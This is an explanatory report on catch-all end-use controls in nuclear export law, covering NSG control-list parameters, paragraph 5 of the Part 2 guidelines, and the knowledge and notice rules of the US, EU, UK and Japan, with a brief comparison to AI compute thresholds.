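# Catch-all end-use controls in nuclear trade, and whether an AI treaty needs one

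## How nuclear control lists work and what they leave out

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a licence from its government before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In nuclear trade, these laws aim to keep weapons programmes from buying what they cannot make, while letting power stations, hospitals and factories buy what they need. They rely mainly on lists. Governments agree on a catalogue of sensitive goods, describe each one as exactly as they can, and require a licence for anything that fits a description.

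A British company that wants to sell reactor equipment abroad applies to the government's Export Control Joint Unit. Under the UK government's *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'*, last updated in September 2025, the applicant must name a contact at the end-user (in general, the last party to receive the item in the form in which it was exported), describe the intended use in full, and break the goods down by country of origin. Officials then assess the risk and ask the receiving country's government for formal promises, including one that the item will not go into a nuclear weapon. Most exporters should allow four months for that government's answer. Exporting controlled goods without the correct licence is a crime.

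### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its two lists

The lists come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of 48 governments that agree on common guidelines for nuclear and nuclear-related exports. Seven supplier states began meeting in London in 1975, a year after India's test explosion showed that technology sold for peaceful purposes could be used to make a bomb. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes the guidelines as a common standard among countries that compete for the same markets. The competition matters because a supplier that refuses a sale on its own may lose the order to a less scrupulous rival.

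The group is not based on a treaty, has no secretariat or general budget, and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and it does not approve or refuse individual sales. Each government writes the guidelines into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The UK government's (2025) consolidated control list marks each entry that originates in an international agreement with a code letter, such as T for one NSG list and N for the other. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, three US agencies share responsibility for export controls, and the Department of Commerce handles the goods that also have ordinary uses.

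The Trigger List, annexed to Part 1 of the guidelines, covers nuclear material and the equipment and technology "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, such as reactor vessels, fuel cladding, and plants that separate isotopes or reprocess spent fuel. It is called the Trigger List because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should send such an item to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state has accepted safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

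The dual-use list, annexed to Part 2, covers industrial goods such as machine tools, furnaces, lasers, special metals and pumps. It was created in 1992 because of Iraq, though the NSG's own accounts do not name the country. Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, but it ran a secret weapons programme by buying industrial goods that were on no list and using them to build Trigger List equipment. Under Part 2, before a supplier government authorises a sale of dual-use goods, it should obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use them and an assurance that they will not be used in an unsafeguarded nuclear plant or for a "nuclear explosive activity". The NSG defines that term as research on, or development, manufacture, testing or maintenance of, a nuclear explosive device or its parts.

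The two lists define their goods in different ways. A reactor vessel is recognisable by its purpose, but the same lathe can cut parts for a gearbox or a bomb, so a list of dual-use goods has to identify the worrying lathes by something other than what their makers intended. The newest official account, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), calls the Trigger List illustrative and the dual-use list definitive, with entries worded narrowly to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". The narrow wording consists mostly of numerical specifications.

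### How a parameter works

A parameter is a measurable property, such as size, strength or frequency, whose value determines whether an item is on the list. Two entries from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) show how parameters work, with values as of July 2023.

A vacuum pump is on the list if it has all of three characteristics:

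- an input throat, the opening through which it draws gas, of 380 mm or more;
- a pumping speed of 15 cubic metres per second or more;
- the ability to produce an ultimate vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals, which is about one part in 7.6 million of atmospheric pressure.

Technical notes specify that pumping speed is measured with nitrogen or air, and ultimate vacuum at the pump's inlet with the inlet blocked off. A pump with a 400 mm throat and an excellent vacuum is not on the list if it moves only 14 cubic metres per second, because a listed pump must meet all three criteria.

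The entry for aluminium alloys covers tubes and solid cylinders with an outside diameter of more than 75 mm if the alloy is "capable of" an ultimate tensile strength (the pulling stress it withstands before it breaks) of 460 megapascals or more at 20 °C. The words "capable of" cover the metal before or after heat treatment, so a buyer cannot avoid the entry by ordering soft tubes and hardening them later. A tube of exactly 75 mm is not listed, even if its alloy meets the strength condition.

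The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not publish its reasons for individual values such as 380 mm and 75 mm. It explains on its website, in general terms, that governments setting a parameter discuss the proliferation risk, the item's other applications, its availability, the number of possible suppliers and the scale of non-nuclear use. Together these considerations suggest a threshold above which ordinary industrial demand is low, so that most trade falls below it and the few sales above it justify official review.

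The pump entry fits that reading. Most laboratories and workshops use far smaller pumps, and a 380 mm opening is for installations that must keep a large volume nearly empty, including plants that separate uranium isotopes. But nothing physical changes at the exact thresholds, and negotiators seem to have chosen round numbers in about the right place. The 380 mm figure is almost exactly 15 inches, and 13.3 millipascals is one ten-thousandth of a torr, an older unit of pressure.

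Demand can explain only part of the aluminium entry. The strength condition excludes the alloys used in window frames and ladders, which break at much lower stress, and leaves the sort that aircraft makers buy. The diameter condition seems to come from what a weapons programme needs. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a strong, light tube called a rotor. Several neighbouring entries also start at 75 mm: mandrels for forming rotors with inside diameters of 75 to 650 mm, machines that wind fibre into tubes in that range, and the bellows for joining rotor sections. So the aluminium threshold is probably 75 mm because narrower tubes interest centrifuge builders less, with the side effect of sparing the trade in narrow tubing.

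One entry, for pulsed carbon dioxide lasers, does include its reasoning. It covers lasers that, among other things, have an average output above 500 watts and pulses shorter than 200 billionths of a second. According to a note, industrial lasers for cutting and welding, typically of 1 to 5 kilowatts, fall outside the entry because they emit either a continuous beam or longer pulses. The drafters could therefore separate the two markets by how the beam is emitted, even though the industrial lasers are more powerful.

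### What the numbers buy, and what they cost

A numerical threshold is easy to apply. A sales clerk with a data sheet can tell in minutes whether a pump needs a licence, without knowing anything about uranium or the customer, and a clerk in another country should reach the same answer. Officials never see the many sales that fall below the threshold. This suits the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), which told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it aims to permit as much legitimate commerce as possible and to reduce the licensing burden where practicable.

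The drawback of a fixed threshold is that it treats almost identical items differently. Under the list, a pump with a 379 mm throat needs no licence, whoever buys it, though it would serve a weapons programme about as well as one a millimetre wider. The drafters know this, and some provisions address items just outside a threshold. A lathe is on the list if it positions its tool to better than 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). If a maker states an accuracy of 8 micrometres or better for an unlisted model, the maker should have to reaffirm the figure every eighteen months, in case the model has improved enough to be listed. The list also covers software and encryption keys that would raise an unlisted frequency changer, a device that can control the speed of a centrifuge motor, to the listed performance. These provisions deal with goods that cross a threshold after sale, but not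 with goods that stay below it and are still good enough for a weapons programme.

### Three ways to stay off the list

The most visible way goods fall outside a control list is by not reaching one of its technical parameters, and buyers can deliberately choose goods just under the threshold.

Other goods are too common to list. When the NSG considers adding an item, it asks whether the item can be controlled at all and whether controlling it would be feasible and useful. An item may therefore matter a great deal to a bomb-maker and still stay off the list because thousands of firms sell it and millions of customers have legitimate reasons to buy it. The exemptions in the dual-use list show the same reasoning on a smaller scale. They cover robots designed for spray-painting cars, superconducting magnets exported as part of a medical scanner, and beryllium in the form of emeralds. They also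 cover software that shops sell from stock without restriction and that users can install without much help from the supplier. Most of these exemptions carry little risk, since a paint robot, for example, is of modest use to a weapons laboratory. The retail software exemption, however, depends on how widely people can buy the product, regardless of what it can do.

The lists also leave out items whose use nobody foresaw. The first of the NSG's questions is "have proliferators actually sought these items?", which relies on evidence of past attempts. A substitute material, or an ordinary instrument put to a new purpose, has no record of suspicious purchases until someone is caught buying it. Iraq's purchases before 1991 showed this weakness on a large scale, and the group responded with a new list. It has kept the lists under review since then. A three-year overhaul that ended in 2013 produced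 54 amendments, and a standing group of technical experts now advises on entries to add, delete or update.

Even so, the procedure is slow by design, because every change needs the agreement of 48 governments. The NSG publishes changes once a year, the IAEA issues a consolidated text every three years, and each government chooses which of the two dates to act on, so the same item can need a licence in one member state well before it needs one in another. The change the group reported from its 2025 plenary gives an idea of the pace. It lowered the temperature range in the entry for turboexpanders, machines used in making heavy water, to match their actual operating temperatures, and added helium to the entry.

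### Looking at the use instead of the item

A catch-all control, also called an end-use control, requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended or suspected use. The NSG added one to its Part 2 guidelines in 2004, for member governments to put into national law. It can cover items left off the lists for any of the reasons above. The pump with the 379 mm throat needs no licence if it is going to a maker of coated glass, but it needs one if it is meant for a bomb.

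For a listed pump, the measurements determine whether the seller must apply for a licence, and officials consider the buyer and the stated purpose when deciding whether to grant it. Under a catch-all, the purpose determines whether the seller must apply. A few Trigger List entries also depend on use, such as the one for very pure graphite, which counts only if it is for a nuclear reactor. But a seller can usually tell from a data sheet whether an item is listed, while a catch-all depends on facts that the buyer knows and may wish to hide.

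Rules for artificial intelligence can also set numerical limits, such as a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which regulation applies to an AI training run. In a training run, a developer produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large quantities of data. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Like a parameter, a compute threshold can be counted and stands in for something harder to measure. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a run of 9 × 10^24 would not be covered, whatever the finished model could do. Unlike the width of a pump, FLOP add up over time. In that respect a compute threshold is closer to the Trigger List's allowance for natural uranium, which exempts exports of less than 500 kg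 to any one country in a calendar year.

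## What the NSG catch-all says and where it came from

The United States was licensing unlisted goods based on their end use about twenty years before the NSG added a similar rule to its guidelines in 2004. Germany and the European Union adopted such controls in the 1990s, and the NSG's wording came from a European proposal.

### The American rules

According to *"Catch All" Controls*, a talk by a senior analyst at the Department of Commerce (Nilsson 2000), US officials in the 1970s ran one of the broadest export control systems in the world but had no way to stop buyers from making weapons of mass destruction with ordinary goods that needed no licence. Nilsson says the government therefore began in the early 1980s to control such goods when they were for nuclear end uses. The rules applied to buyers and uses directly or indirectly linked to making nuclear weapons, reactors or fuel.

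Before and during the Gulf War of 1990–91, US officials found that Iraq had used low-grade dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles, which the nuclear rule did not cover. The government responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which covers weapons of mass destruction in general. Nilsson describes the initiative as "our fancy name" for catch-all controls.

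Nilsson links this change to a steep fall in licensing. The United States processed 175,000 individual export licences in 1980 but fewer than 13,000 in 1999, after the government removed many controls as the Cold War ended. By 2000, more than 95 per cent of US exports were not on any control list. A government that shortens its lists can no longer review most sales in advance, and Nilsson presents the catch-all as a way to make up for this. Companies could compete abroad with less paperwork, and officials could still stop a sale if the exporter had reason to believe it would serve a weapons programme.

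The licence figures cover all export controls, and many of the goods freed in those years had probably been controlled because of the Soviet Union, not because of any nuclear use. The nuclear catch-all is also older than most of the decline, so shorter lists cannot explain why it began. They do help explain why it became more important, since officials can control an item that has left a list only on the basis of its end use.

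In 1997 the NSG's member governments also deleted oscilloscopes and transient recorders, instruments that capture very fast electrical signals, from the part of their own dual-use list that covers equipment for nuclear tests. The reason they gave, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998), was "developments in nuclear-related technology". After that, the Part 2 guidelines no longer called for a licence to sell an oscilloscope, even to a weapons laboratory.

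Under the 1998 guidelines, a government could stop such a sale, but the group did not expect it to. Members were to set up licensing procedures for the goods on the list. Each supplier also kept "discretion" to apply the guidelines to "other items of significance", but this was of little use to a government whose own law allowed it to license only listed goods.

### From Europe to Göteborg

Germany added a catch-all to its export regulations in the early 1990s, after it emerged that German firms had helped weapons programmes in Iraq and Libya. The European Union's first common regulation on dual-use exports, adopted in 1994, contained one for all member states. In March 2004 the NSG's Consultative Group, which works on the guidelines between the annual plenary meetings, confirmed agreement on an EU proposal to add catch-all language to Part 2. The plenary in Göteborg, Sweden, adopted the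 language that May.

According to the NSG history that the IAEA circulated in May 2026, the catch-all was meant to give governments a national legal basis for controlling unlisted items. The older text had not ensured that they had one.

A few weeks before the Göteborg meeting, the UN Security Council had adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to set up domestic controls, including "end-user controls", against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution binds every UN member, while the NSG then had 40 members and its guidelines are not binding. But the resolution is much less specific than the guidelines. A state could read "end-user controls" as a duty to check who receives the goods on its control list, and so have no catch-all. The NSG argues that applying its guidelines helps governments meet the resolution. This is fair for end-user controls, because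 paragraph 5 of the guidelines spells out one form they can take.

### Paragraph 5, phrase by phrase

The catch-all is paragraph 5 of the Part 2 guidelines. In its main sentence, supplier governments undertake that their own laws should require an authorisation to transfer any item not on the dual-use list if the item is or may be intended, wholly or partly, for work linked to a nuclear explosive activity. Two short sentences on procedure and refusals follow.

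Paragraph 5 says what governments "should ensure". "Should" is the usual verb in the guidelines and marks a political commitment, which no court enforces. "Ensure" concerns a result, so national legislation itself has to require a licence, and it is not enough for officials to discourage a doubtful sale by telephone. An exporter's duty comes from the law its government passes, not from paragraph 5. Officials may grant the licence, so the paragraph is not a ban.

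Paragraph 5 can apply to any item. It has no minimum value, quantity or level of performance, and its main sentence does not exempt goods sold to the public in shops. It also sets no limit on destination. The NSG's Basic Principle, which sets out when a supplier should refuse to export listed goods, refers to nuclear explosive activity in "a non-nuclear-weapon state". Paragraph 5 lacks those words, so on a literal reading it also covers an unlisted pump for the arsenal of a recognised nuclear power.

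The phrase "are or may be intended" keeps so wide a rule workable. A rule based on what goods can do would require a licence for most of the trade in machine tools. Basing the rule on intention narrows it to the few sales where somebody has a weapons use in mind. The words "may be" widen it again by letting a government require a licence when the purpose is uncertain. Without them, the paragraph would cover only cases in which the buyer's plan was already established, and a buyer with such a plan has every reason to hide it.

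The phrase leaves open whose intention counts. Presumably it is the final user's, but a dealer who orders valves for stock may have no view about their use, while the dealer's customer has a definite one. The natural reading covers both, since the phrase describes the goods as intended for a use without naming who intends it.

The words **"in their entirety or in part"** extend the rule to items only partly intended for a weapons programme. If a factory orders a hundred pressure gauges, ninety for its own boilers and ten for a weapons laboratory next door, the order falls within the rule. The words can also cover a machine bought for one of its components, or a furnace that a weapons programme will use two days a week.

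The NSG has a more cautious rule for listed components. An unlisted machine that contains a listed part is controlled only if that part is the machine's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it or put it to another use. In the general notes to the list, in both the 1998 and 2023 texts, governments also promise to keep seeking "a workable definition for component parts". The catch-all avoids the need for a definition by using the words "in part".

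The Basic Principle covers listed goods "for use in" a nuclear explosive activity. Paragraph 5 uses the looser phrase "in connection with", which can cover goods that never touch a weapon, such as the air-conditioning of a building where engineers test detonators. Because "nuclear explosive activity" is already a broad term, the two phrases together extend far into the ordinary running of a weapons establishment. The paragraph doesn't state how close the connection must be. Office chairs for the same building are arguably "in connection with" the work done there, and a government that wants to leave them uncontrolled has to rely on common sense or its own regulations.

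### What the paragraph leaves out

The largest omission from paragraph 5 is "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity", which can produce the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. The Basic Principle protects against both this and nuclear explosive activity, but paragraph 5 mentions only explosive activity. Unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity means building, running or doing research on reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and similar facilities where the state has no obligation to accept IAEA safeguards, or does not meet its obligation.

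Suppose a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty is building an enrichment plant without safeguards and declares that it will make fuel for power stations. If a pump for the plant is on the dual-use list, a supplier government should refuse it because the plant has no safeguards. If the pump falls just short of the list, that reason is not enough, and the government has to conclude that the plant is, or may be, connected with a weapon.

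That conclusion will often be easy to reach, because "may be intended" and "in connection with" are broad phrases and a secret enrichment plant is hard to explain in any other way. But it is a judgement about motive, on which two supplier governments can disagree, whereas the Basic Principle relies on a fact that both can check. The omission also matters because, according to the same IAEA history, almost all the export licences that NSG members have refused concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Nilsson's account shows that the drafters had a wider model available, since the American rule of the early 1980s already covered reactors and fuel.

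The group has not published a reason for the narrower scope. The most likely explanation is that the clause came from Europe, because the EU's own catch-all is about weapons and the missiles that carry them.

The catch-all clause also does not mention nuclear terrorism. The NSG widened its guidelines in 2002 to cover it, and the Basic Principle now forbids transferring listed goods where there is an unacceptable risk that terrorists will get them. A nuclear bomb built by a terrorist group would count as a nuclear explosive device under paragraph 5, but a device that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosive would not, so the clause does not cover unlisted items for making the second kind.

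Paragraph 5 also sets no knowledge standard, meaning it does not say what an exporter must know or suspect before its duty begins. Read literally, it requires a company to get authorisation to ship a valve that the customer intends to use for a weapon, even if the company does not know this. No government could fairly punish a company that did not know, so each has added its own standard, and these standards do not all match.

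The guidelines also give officials little direction on how to decide applications. The Basic Principle covers only listed items, those "identified in the Annex". Governments can borrow the factors that paragraph 4 sets out for licensing in general, such as whether the goods suit the stated use and whether the buyer has a record of secret procurement. Otherwise they apply the requirement "in accordance with their domestic licensing practices", so one government may answer in a week and another in three months. The text does not require governments to tell exporters which buyers concern them.

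### Sharing refusals

The last sentence of the paragraph deals with denials, which are government decisions to refuse a licence. For goods on the dual-use list, the NSG has had a firm procedure since 1992. A government that refuses a sale notifies the others, and they should not approve a transfer of such goods without first consulting the government that refused.

For unlisted goods, members "are encouraged to share information" but have no duty to notify or consult. The United States runs an information system for the group, and the group's licensing and enforcement experts meet regularly, so the weakness is that sharing is voluntary. A government that refuses to approve the export of an unlisted pump may keep the refusal to itself. A second supplier can then approve the sale in good faith, and a buyer who spreads an order over several countries is harder to notice.

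Governments may have had reasons not to share details of catch-all denials. A denial for a listed item concerns a product that every member recognises as sensitive, whereas a catch-all denial reflects suspicion of a particular customer, perhaps based on intelligence that the government would not give to dozens of others, some of them rivals. That would justify keeping the grounds secret, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the name of the buyer and the item, which is the minimum that another licensing office would need.

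### Whether so loose a clause harmonises much

One fair criticism of paragraph 5 is that governments with very different laws all comply with it. Practice varies even within the European Union, where one dual-use regulation applies in every member state and the national measures under it are published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Bulgaria's export control act requires a licence for unlisted items where the conditions of the EU regulation are met. Czech law also requires one as soon as the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a use that the regulation covers. An exporter with only a suspicion could therefore need a licence in the Czech Republic but not in Bulgaria for the same sale. NSG members outside the EU share only paragraph 5, so there is no reason to expect their practice to be more alike.

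The usual reply is that the NSG decides by consensus and its members would have accepted nothing tighter. Events at Göteborg give this some support. The 40 members adopted the catch-all there but, according to the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy organisation, failed to agree on two Bush administration proposals. One would have made tougher IAEA inspections a condition of nuclear supply. Argentina and Brazil, which had not accepted those inspections, had reservations, and Russia wanted to limit the condition to exports for enrichment and reprocessing. The other, which would have kept enrichment and reprocessing technology from spreading to new countries, met more resistance.

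This evidence is indirect. The American proposals would have restricted what whole countries could buy and affected the ambitions of particular members. A catch-all involves governments amending their own export laws, which most had less reason to resist. The failure of the American proposals shows how easily a few members could block a text, but not that anyone proposed a stricter catch-all and failed.

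The reply also explains some of the gaps better than others. A common standard of knowledge would have required aligning the criminal law of 40 countries, which the group plausibly could not have done. The fuel-cycle gap and the soft wording on denials are harder to excuse, because members had already accepted the wider scope and the duty to consult for listed goods in 1992 and could have extended those commitments.

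The catch-all, in paragraph 5 of the guidelines, reads the same in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) as in the July 2023 edition. The changes the NSG has announced since then concern its control list, which it updated in July 2025, and its advice on good practice. In April 2026 the IAEA published a consolidated text that includes the decisions of the previous three years. The NSG's own history, issued the following month, mentions no change to the catch-all after 2004. The 2023 wording therefore very probably still stands.

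NSG members agreed in 2004 that each of them should have the legal power to stop exports of unlisted items. This matters most in countries that lacked the power, where officials who learned of a suspicious shipment of valves might previously have had no grounds to hold it. Because the group keeps its meetings confidential, it is difficult for outsiders to establish how many countries changed their laws as a result, or how often they have used the power. Exporters' obligations vary with national law, above all in how much a seller must know or suspect before it has to apply for a licence.

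## When an exporter's duty begins: knowledge, suspicion and official notice

A catch-all binds the seller of an unlisted item if the seller knows or suspects that the item is for a weapons programme, or if the government tells the seller that the export needs a licence. An official notice creates the duty regardless of what the seller knows or suspects.

Knowledge and suspicion depend on what the seller has learned from the customer and the order. A seller who knows has little room for doubt, while a seller who suspects has some reason to think a weapons use is possible and hasn't been able to rule it out. Official notice depends on what the government has learned, perhaps from intelligence the seller will never see.

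Suppose a trading company orders 100 vacuum pumps from a manufacturer. Each pump has a throat of 379 mm, 1 mm below the control list's minimum, and the order gives the destination only as "a process plant". The buyer's country enriches uranium, and no supplier government exempts it from catch-all controls. Whether the manufacturer needs a licence depends on where it operates and what else it learns.

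### The American rule

The American nuclear catch-all is section 744.2 of the Export Administration Regulations. The eCFR is the US government's online code of federal regulations, and the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* gives the section as it stood in August 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, at the time of export, that the item will directly or indirectly serve one of these activities:

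- nuclear explosive activities, which the American text defines much as the NSG does;
- work on unsafeguarded reactors, plants that convert nuclear material or make fuel, and separate stores of nuclear material;
- work on plants that reprocess irradiated material, produce heavy water, separate isotopes or make reactor fuel containing plutonium, with or without safeguards.

Unlike paragraph 5 of the NSG guidelines, the American rule covers the fuel cycle, and it applies to the most sensitive plants, such as enrichment plants, even when they are under safeguards and IAEA inspectors visit regularly. The section gives no reason for this, but the likely one is that the owner of such a plant could later expel the inspectors and produce weapons material.

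The rule covers exports from the United States, re-exports, and transfers inside a foreign country. A foreign trading company that has bought American pumps therefore needs an American licence to resell them to an enrichment plant in its own city, if it knows they are going there.

Twenty-two countries are exempt from the rule on knowledge. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 744*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, lists them. They are mostly Western European states, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Turkey. The bureau last amended the list in 2001, when it added Austria, Finland, Ireland and Sweden (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2001). The same rule noted that Brazil, Latvia and Ukraine had joined the NSG, but it did not exempt them from the catch-all.

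For many items on its nuclear list, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for export to every destination except a group of NSG members, which the 2001 rule expanded to include Brazil. An American firm can send a listed pump to a Brazilian glassworks without a nuclear licence, but it needs one if it knows that the pump is for a Brazilian enrichment plant, because section 744.2 applies in addition to the list and covers both listed and unlisted items.

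### What "know" means in American law

US export regulations define knowledge more broadly than everyday usage does. The definition includes certainty, or near certainty, and also "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. Officials may infer such awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. According to a post on New York University law school's compliance blog, the high-probability test has been in the regulations since 1996 and targets "willful blindness". A manager therefore can't avoid the duty by telling the sales staff not to ask what the process plant makes.

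The definition also covers the variants "reason to know" and "reason to believe". The Export Law Blog, which quotes it in full, points out that the definition does not settle when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. In a large firm, an engineer may recognise what a set of pumps is for while the clerk who ships them does not.

The regulations give no figure for a "high probability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (October 2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not". An exporter would have knowledge if a reasonable person in its position would conclude from the circumstances that the fact was more likely than not. Read literally, this would lower the threshold to just over 50 per cent. If the pump manufacturer put the chance of a weapons use at 60 per cent, it would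 have knowledge under the proposal, but under the existing definition it could argue that 60 per cent is not high.

The bureau denied that it was changing anything. It said that, in its experience, companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable, and that a business that found signs of a weapons use would either apply for a licence or drop the sale. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2004), which represents small businesses within the US government, disagreed. It cited court decisions that treat "more likely than not" as the ordinary civil standard of proof and "high probability" as part of a stricter one, and it concluded that the new wording could make firms liable that were not liable under the old wording.

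The Office of Advocacy had the stronger argument. The bankruptcy cases it relied on are not closely related to export control, but American courts do treat the two phrases as different standards, and a judge would not have had to accept the bureau's assurance that they meant the same thing.

Under the proposal, an exporter could report an order's suspicious features, and how it had resolved them, to the bureau before shipping. If the bureau agreed, or told the exporter that it would not respond, the exporter would be safe from enforcement over those features, provided it had held nothing back. The bureau expected to answer most reports within 45 days. Several of the 18 comments it received called the procedure too long and complicated, and some suggested that an ordinary licence application would be simpler. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) withdrew the whole proposal two years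 later, having concluded that it would neither clarify exporters' duties nor make the rules more effective.

The older definition has since become more demanding in practice. A 2025 settlement was based on an exporter's awareness of a high probability, without proof of actual knowledge. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes this as an escalation in the bureau's use of the full definition.

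### Official notice in American law

Under paragraph (b) of section 744.2, the bureau may tell a person that a particular export needs a licence, or that specified items need one when they go to a certain end-user. It may do this when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, any of the listed nuclear activities, so officials do not have to show that the buyer intends to make a weapon. The paragraph contains no exemption for the 22 countries, so on its wording the bureau could stop a shipment to a German dealer if it believed the dealer would pass the goods on.

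The bureau can notify a single firm, or notify all exporters by amending the regulations. An individual notice must come from, or at the direction of, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. Officials may give it by telephone, which lets them stop a shipment already at the airport, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. A firm that has received no notice must still act on its own knowledge, so the lack of notice is not a defence.

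### The European Union

Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) treats official notice, knowledge and suspicion differently. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority has informed it that unlisted items "are or may be intended", wholly or partly, for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. If an exporter only has grounds for suspicion, the regulation imposes no duty, but it allows each member state to require a licence under national law.

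Under the common EU rule, an authority can act if the items "may be" for a weapon, but an exporter's own duty to notify arises only if it is aware that they "are" for one. A manufacturer that knows there is a risk, but not whether the items are for a weapon, therefore has no duty to notify. American law could cover the same manufacturer if the probability of weapons use were high.

The EU's duty to notify has an advantage for business, because officials can review the notification and let the sale proceed without a licence, whereas in the United States an exporter that knows of a prohibited end use must apply for one. However, Article 4 sets no deadline for the officials' decision, so the exporter has to wait or take a considerable legal risk.

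The EU rule covers weapons, not the fuel cycle, so knowing that a pump is for a safeguarded enrichment plant does not trigger an exporter's duty under Article 4.

The EU goes further than the NSG's voluntary sharing of information. A government that requires a licence for an unlisted item must give the other member states and the European Commission relevant information, particularly about the item and the end-user, unless it considers the case too sensitive. Under Article 4, the procedures member states use to examine one another's valid refusals also apply to unlisted items.

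### Which EU states act on suspicion

In May 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union listed 16 of the 27 member states as having a national rule that covers exporters who suspect a weapons use. Nearly all of these rules require a licence if the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" that the items are or may be for such a use. The 16 states are Belgium (only in Flanders and Wallonia), Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Croatia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia, Finland and Sweden. The 11 without such a rule are Germany, France and the Netherlands, which are three of the EU's largest exporters, and Spain, Poland, Portugal, Greece, Slovakia, Estonia, Cyprus and Malta.

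The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) had listed only eight states, counting Belgium's partial rule. Over the following four years, nine states joined the list and the Netherlands left it. This doubling exaggerates how much the law changed, because some of the laws are older than their listing. Italy's decree has been in force since February 2018, yet the 2022 notice lists Italy as having no suspicion rule for exports. The notice cites the same article of that decree as the basis for Italy's controls on brokers, so the omission was probably a reporting error.

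Other additions do reflect new law. Ireland's rule took effect in August 2024, and Romania's is in a 2022 ordinance that the earlier notice does not cite. For several of the rest, including Sweden and Lithuania, the published references don't show when the suspicion clause was introduced. Some governments have therefore adopted the stricter standard since 2022, but the evidence doesn't establish that the number has doubled.

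The Dutch change goes the other way. The 2022 notice cited a Dutch act and a decree as requiring a licence on suspicion, but the 2026 notice lists only "no", without explanation. A Dutch pump manufacturer may therefore have had a duty in 2022 that it no longer has.

### The United Kingdom

British law has had a suspicion rule since before the NSG had a catch-all. The UK government's *Dual-Use and Related Goods (Export Control) Regulations 1995* prohibited exporting goods that the exporter had grounds for suspecting might be used in a weapons programme, unless the exporter had made "all reasonable enquiries" and satisfied itself that the goods would not be.

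Article 6 of the UK's *Export Control Order 2008* (2008) keeps that design. It applies when a person has grounds for suspecting that dual-use items outside the control list are or may be for "WMD purposes", meaning weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them. The person then needs a licence to send the items abroad unless, after all reasonable enquiries about their proposed use, the person is satisfied that they will not serve those purposes. Suspicion thus starts a duty to investigate, and an exporter who is satisfied by the answers may ship without asking anyone.

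Official guidance is stricter than the order. The UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* requires an exporter to apply for a licence and wait for the result if it knows, suspects or has been told by the government that a sale may be for WMD purposes. The exporter must also keep detailed records of what it did to resolve its concerns. The guidance does not mention that an exporter can clear up a suspicion through its own enquiries. A careful firm will follow the guidance and apply, but a firm that asked searching questions, received convincing answers and shipped without a licence would still have a defence under the order.

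The guidance also extends the control to indirect help. It names the infrastructure of a weapons programme, university research that could lead to such weapons, and civil nuclear reactors where there is a risk of fissile material being diverted. This brings British practice closer to the American rule on nuclear plants, although the British test still depends on a weapons purpose, while the type of plant alone can meet the American one.

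The UK's departure from the EU left two versions of the underlying regulation in force. According to the UK government's *UK strategic export controls*, Great Britain applies a retained version of the EU's 2009 regulation alongside the 2008 order, while Northern Ireland applies the EU's 2021 regulation.

### Japan and China

In Japan, an exporter needs a licence if either of two triggers applies. Practitioners call these the "inform" and "objective" requirements. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs the system.

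The inform requirement applies when the minister notifies the exporter in writing. According to Timewell, a Japanese company that sells compliance software, the objective requirement combines a check on the use of the goods with a check on the end-user. A 2001 ministerial ordinance defines when a use counts as a risk. For both checks, the exporter has to look at particular facts about the transaction, whatever it privately thinks.

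METI publishes the End User List to help exporters check end users. It names foreign organisations whose involvement in weapons work METI cannot rule out. The version that took effect in December 2023 had 706 entries from 15 countries and regions, 36 more entries than before (METI, *Review of the End User List*, 2023). METI revised the list again in September 2025, and its *Review of the End User List* (2025) covers conventional weapons as well. The list falls between a general rule and an official notice, because METI uses it to warn every exporter about a buyer without ordering anyone to stop a particular sale.

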